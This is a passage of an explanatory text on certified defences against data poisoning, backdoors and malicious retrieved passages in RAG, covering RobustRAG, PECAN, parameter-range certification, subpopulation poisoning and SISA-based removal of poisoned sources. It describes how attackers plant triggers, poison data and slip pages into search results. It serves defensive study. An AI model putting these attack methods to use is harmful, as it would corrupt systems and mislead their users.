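The sources in these experiments were artificial, and the four medical teachers shared much of their data. Narang and colleagues also did not test sources that adapt their data to the combination rule. Real vendors might use the same commercial model to write their examples. If that model had a hidden preference, all the teachers could learn it, and the student would then learn it as part of the skill.

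### Isolating documents at answer time

Many systems also search for documents when a user asks a question and give the results to the language model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can then influence an answer by getting one malicious page into the search results, without poisoning any training data.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which isolates retrieved documents much as sandboxed learning isolates partitions of training data. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, or from small groups of passages, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A malicious passage can control the answer from its own group but not the others.

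Different wordings are a problem here too, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" give the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the common keywords and asks the model to answer the question again using only those instead of the passages.

Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them malicious, and a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept. Among the nine honest answers, "Everest" appears in six, "Nepal" in two and "Fuji" in none. The malicious passage can add at most one to each count, so "Everest" is always kept, "Fuji" is always excluded, and the attacker can decide only whether "Nepal" is included. To certify the result, the trainer runs the model with and without "Nepal" and checks that both final answers are correct. With more borderline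 keywords, the trainer must check every combination, and Xiang and colleagues give up on certification when there are more than about 15.

For longer answers, another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the nine honest passages give the leading token a total of 6.2 and the runner-up 1.1, a single malicious passage cannot change which token is chosen. When the totals are close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence through the search results.

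On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. When one passage in ten was malicious, it guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system guaranteed none. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from more than 90% to about 10%. These tests used 2024-era models such as Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

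Isolation reduces accuracy less here than in training, because every passage goes to the same fully trained model. It can still cause errors when an answer depends on facts from two passages. Larger groups of passages help with such questions but leave fewer separate answers to outvote the attacker's. The method also needs more useful passages than malicious ones, so it offers little protection on an obscure topic if the attacker has written most of the pages about it.

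## Testing the system and removing a poisoned source

A trainer who has built an ensemble needs to know how well it answers and whether its partitions are really isolated, but ordinary accuracy tests measure only how well it answers.

### Measuring accuracy and finding faults

The trainer should first train one ordinary model on all the data and compare its accuracy with the ensemble's to measure how much accuracy is lost by partitioning. The trainer should then plot certified accuracy against the size of the attack. Suppose an ensemble answers eight of ten test questions correctly, with certificates of 8, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0. Its certified accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% against one corrupt source, 40% against five and 20% against eight. The drop from 80% to 60% comes from the two correct answers with a certificate of zero, which a single corrupt source might overturn.

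Several readings together usually point to a particular fault:

| Reading | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The ensemble and its base models are all much less accurate than the undivided model | Too many partitions, so each has too little data |
| The base models are fairly accurate, but the ensemble is hardly better | The base models make the same mistakes, perhaps because they share a seed or a pretrained component |
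| A few base models are much worse than the rest | Unequal sources, which leave some partitions small or without whole classes |
| Many certificates are zero, mostly for a few classes | Too few partitions contain those classes |
| Average accuracy is good, but accuracy on one group of inputs is poor | Few sources cover that group, and the other models outvote theirs |
| A certificate is larger than half the number of partitions | A mistake in the calculation |

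None of these readings reveals a leak between partitions, and a leak can improve them. For example, sharing image descriptions made Levine and Feizi's traffic-sign models much more accurate but also let poisoned images affect every vote.

To look for leaks, the trainer can run the whole unchanged pipeline twice from the same raw data and compare the saved base models. If any differ, training is not deterministic and the certificates are invalid. If they all match, the trainer rewrites one source's data and runs the pipeline again. If the partitions are formed by source, at most one base model should change.

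The rewritten source should be as difficult to handle as possible, whether because it is very large, is full of new words and extreme values, or is made of copies of other sources' pages. A small sample of the data is enough to test the code. Passing the test doesn't prove that the partitions are isolated, since a different change might still expose a leak.

Simulated attacks are another check. An attack should not change an answer if it corrupts no more sources than the answer's certificate covers. If corrupting three sources changes an answer with a certificate of 8, the system has a leak or a bug.

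### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. If the ensemble misidentifies a bird and the certificate is 40, the answer would stay wrong even if 40 honest sources uploaded correctly labelled pictures, just as it would stay the same if 40 sources were poisoned.

The certificate also starts from the data the trainer used, which may already be poisoned. Suppose attackers control 60 of 100 partitions and all 60 models give the same false answer. That answer wins by 60 votes to 40 and gets a certificate of about 10. The theorem is still correct, but it only rules out an attack through about ten corrupt sources, and this one used 60. A large certificate is reassuring only if the trainer has good reason to think the attacker controls fewer sources than the certified number.

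A backdoor attack adds a trigger to the input as well as poisoning the training data. In the earlier example, 30 models voted "heron", 14 "stork" and 6 "crane", which gave a certificate of 8. If a sticker on the photograph changes the votes to 22, 20 and 8, the certificate for the new photograph is only 1. We can therefore learn little about triggered inputs from certificates computed on a clean test set.

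Researchers differ on whether partition voting counts as a defence against backdoors. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists it as a defence against poisoning but not against backdoors. Wang and Feizi count it as a defence against both, but they assume that the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data, which ordinary vote counting can't check.

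### Certifying the input as well

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, remove the assumption by combining partition voting with an existing technique for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. The trainer has to set a limit on the trigger, such as the number of pixels it can change. The method then works as follows:

1. Train one base model on each partition, as usual.
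2. For each base model, try to prove that no change to the input within the limit would alter its answer. If the proof fails, count the model as abstaining.
3. Return the class with the most votes, including the votes of the abstaining models.
4. Calculate the certificate as if the attacker controlled all the abstaining models.

If N₁ models provably vote for the winner, N₂ provably vote for the runner-up and N₃ abstain, the certificate is

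⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃)/2⌋,

with 1 subtracted before halving if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose the proof succeeds for 26 of the 30 "heron" models, 12 of the 14 "stork" models and 4 of the 6 "crane" models. Eight models abstain, so the certificate is (26 − 12 − 8)/2 = 3, compared with 8 from ordinary vote counting. This smaller certificate covers poison and a trigger together, and it holds even if the data are already poisoned and the input already carries the trigger.

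The definition of the runner-up seems to need a correction. As printed, it is the class with the second most votes, but another class may have more provable votes. Suppose all 30 "heron" votes are provable, only 2 of 11 "stork" votes are, and all 9 "crane" votes are. Treating "stork" as the runner-up gives a certificate of 9. But a trigger might switch the nine unproven "stork" models to "crane", and seven poisoned partitions would then be enough for "crane" to win. Computing a certificate against every rival class and keeping the smallest gives the correct value, 6.

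Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a malware-detection dataset that describes each program with 2,351 features. The attacker altered 0.1% of the training examples and then changed three features of each malicious program to make it look harmless. The table shows results with 3,000 partitions. A defence with certificates returns no answer when the certificate is too small to cover this much poison.

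| Defence | Triggered malware accepted as harmless | Triggered malware with no answer | Correct answers on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 98.4% |
| Removing outliers from the training data | 28.7% | – | 94.2% |
| Partition voting | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | – | 89.2% |

Withholding answers accounts for about a third of PECAN's improvement over no defence, but most of its advantage over removing outliers. When PECAN had to answer every time, it accepted about a quarter of the triggered malware, only slightly less than the outlier filter did. Withholding is useful if a person can examine the uncertain programs, but PECAN also gave no answer for 56.4% of the clean test data. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers might disrupt the system by making it withhold answers.

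The 33.9% for partition voting illustrates that its certificates don't account for changes to the programs being classified. Those wrong answers had certificates large enough to cover all the poison. If the certificates were valid, an ensemble trained on clean data would also have accepted the same altered programs, so changing three features was enough to fool it without any poisoning.

PECAN is also hard to apply to large networks. One of the stronger proof techniques took 42 minutes to certify a single small photograph for an ensemble of 100 standard image networks. Faster techniques work only with simpler networks or particular designs.

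### The cost to rare knowledge

Suppose one of 100 partitions contains the only report that a bridge has closed, from a village newspaper, while the other 99 contain only older pages that describe it as open. The ensemble will answer "open". If the newspaper had invented the closure, the training data would be the same, so any rule that accepted the true report would also accept the false one.

The problem also affects facts with several sources. An answer with a certificate of ten sources would survive the deletion of any ten, so a fact supported by only ten sources can receive that certificate only if the ensemble would have given the same answer without them. Majority voting often requires much wider support. Thirty honest sources hashed into 100 partitions reach about 26 of them, so the fact is outvoted if the other 74 models agree on an outdated answer.

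When one partition disagrees with the others, the system could report the disagreement and list that partition's sources. A person may then be able to settle the case, for example by phoning a newspaper on the list. A trainer could instead let certain trusted sources override the vote, but anyone who corrupted those sources could then override it too.

Attackers can also exploit thin coverage. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a group of similar inputs, such as people who share certain characteristics. The attacker finds a group by matching features or by clustering the descriptions a neural network produces, then adds mislabelled examples that resemble its members. The inputs need no trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to see the real training set, only similar data. Adding 126 examples raised the error rate on one group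 of CIFAR-10 images to 74%, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same.

Hashing individual examples may not dilute this attack. If a group has 100 clean examples and the attacker adds 200 mislabelled ones, each of 50 partitions will contain about two clean examples and four mislabelled ones, so the attacker still has about a two-to-one majority in each. Partitioning by source would confine the 200 mislabelled examples to one partition if they all came from one source. But if only three honest sources cover the group, an attacker may need only a few more than three sources to outweigh them.

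Filtering is also difficult because the poisoned examples look like ordinary members of the group. Jagielski and colleagues found that several existing filters had limited success. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can protect models that classify each case using nearby examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, varied widely in vulnerability, even under the strongest available attacks. A trainer should therefore plot certified accuracy separately for each important group, because the overall figure can be 90% even when it is 0% for a group that makes up a tenth of the test set.

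Zhang and colleagues suggest that partitioning could help under-represented groups, because a certificate can show that adding missing examples would not change a prediction. This is useful when the prediction is right, but it also means that adding a few of the missing examples would not correct a wrong one.

### Certifying a single model instead

Some of this drawback comes from dividing the data, which a trainer can avoid by certifying one model trained on all of it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating a range for every parameter that includes every value an attacker could make it take.

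Each parameter's range starts at zero width, because the attacker cannot change the initial parameters. At each training step, the program calculates the highest and lowest gradient that any allowed poisoning could produce, given the current ranges, and widens the ranges to match. If every combination of parameters within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, no allowed attack can change that answer. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the trainer must also clip each example's gradient to a maximum length, because otherwise the ranges would have no limit.

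The calculated ranges can become much too wide. For example, the model y = ax might be trained on ten examples at (1, 2), one of which the attacker can replace with anything. The trainer clips gradients to length 1, starts at the correct slope of 2 and subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient at each step. After 20 steps, the attacker can only have moved the slope to between 1.91 and 2.09, because the honest examples keep pulling it back. The calculated range is 1.49 to 2.51, because each step combines the highest possible slope with the gradient at the lowest possible slope. The two can't occur together, but a calculation that keeps only the ranges can't rule out that combination.

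Sosnin and colleagues describe another reason for loose results. They calculate each parameter's range using the worst set of poisoned examples for that parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same set for all parameters. They acknowledge that this can overestimate the ranges significantly, but the certificates remain valid because the ranges are never too narrow.

| | Partition voting | PECAN | Parameter ranges |
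|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Deterministic training and isolated partitions | The same, plus a limit on the trigger | Known initial parameters and gradient-based training; clipping if the poison is arbitrary |
| Attacks covered | Changes to a limited number of examples or sources | The same, plus triggers within the limit | Changes to a limited number of examples, including backdoors |
| Models to train | One per partition, often hundreds or thousands | One per partition | One |
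| Main drawback | Lower accuracy | Many withheld answers | Ranges that may be too wide to certify much |

Parameter ranges are best suited to attacks that make only small changes to a few examples, because the ranges then stay narrow. They work poorly when one source can upload many documents. A source that adds 500 bad documents uses up 500 of the allowed changes, but in a system partitioned by source it corrupts only one vote.

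*FullCert* (2024) is another method for certifying training and prediction together. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact certificates can also cover a single model, but only against changed labels. Sosnin and colleagues' method handles more kinds of attack, but its bounds are looser.

### Finding and removing a source

Partitions also make it easier to trace an attack and repair the system. If a user reports an input that triggers strange behaviour, the trainer can check which base models give the strange answer and stop counting their votes immediately.

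The trainer then looks for the responsible source. If a suspect partition contains ten sources and one of them introduced the backdoor, the trainer can retrain without half of them, see whether the behaviour disappears, and keep halving the remaining suspects. This takes at most four retraining runs on a small part of the data. If one model's output differs from the others', that is only a reason to investigate, since the difference may come from an honest source such as a village newspaper.

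Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning* so that removing data would take less computation. They wanted to let people withdraw personal data and explicitly did not study poisoning. But they required that, after removal, the system be one the trainer could have obtained without ever using the deleted data, which is a stricter guarantee than a defence against poisoning needs.

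When someone asks for data to be deleted, the trainer deletes it and retrains only the base models that used it. Dividing each partition (also called a shard) into slices reduces the work further. The trainer starts with the first slice, saves the model, continues training on the first two slices together, saves the model again, and so on. To remove a source from the eighth slice, the trainer returns to the model saved after the seventh and repeats the later stages without that source.

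If the source is equally likely to be in any slice, this saves up to a third of the retraining on average. If the source is in the last of 20 slices, repeating only the final stage takes 2/21, or about 10%, of the work of training the partition from scratch, so it makes sense to put the least trusted sources last.

Bourtoule and colleagues divided several datasets into 20 partitions of 50 slices each. Retraining after removing eight examples from shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining a single model, and after removing 18 house-number photographs it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, the speedup after removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times, and the correct class was among the top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often.

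These speed-ups are modest because the deleted examples were scattered at random. If K deleted examples are spread over S equal partitions of a dataset of N examples, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With 20 partitions, 60 deletions affect about 95% of the partitions, so partitioning saves almost no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in practice, at about three deletions per partition.

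A poisoned source usually has many examples to delete at once, so the choice of partitions matters even more. Suppose a trainer has a million documents in 100 partitions and wants to remove one source that supplied 500:

| | Partitions formed by document | Partitions formed by source |
|---|---|---|
| Base models to retrain | About 99 | 1 |
| Documents to retrain on | About 993,000 | About 9,500 |
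| Cost compared with retraining everything | About 99% | About 1% |

If the trainer hashes the 500 documents individually into 20 slices, some will almost certainly be in the first slice, and removing them will require retraining the partition from the beginning. Hashing the source's name instead keeps all 500 in one slice.

Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping the data people were most likely to withdraw, so that deletions would affect fewer partitions. In their test, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that such grouping may make predictions less fair, because the people a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

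This procedure sorts all the data by probability of deletion and fills the partitions in order, so adding one source can move others into different partitions. That would invalidate a voting certificate. A safer version would reserve ten of 100 partitions for unverified accounts and hash each account's name to one of the ten. Attackers who use only unverified accounts could then corrupt at most ten votes, however many accounts they open.

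A system that is easy to repair doesn't necessarily resist poisoning. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that estimate database totals. Each model estimates the total for its own partition, and the system adds the estimates. Removing data works as before, but an attacker who poisons one model can change the sum by any amount.

Retraining one base model doesn't remove a source's influence from anything the partitions share. If a shared backbone was trained on data from the source, the trainer has to retrain the backbone and then every base model that uses it. A student model distilled from the ensemble may have learned from poisoned votes, so the trainer has to collect new votes and retrain the student.
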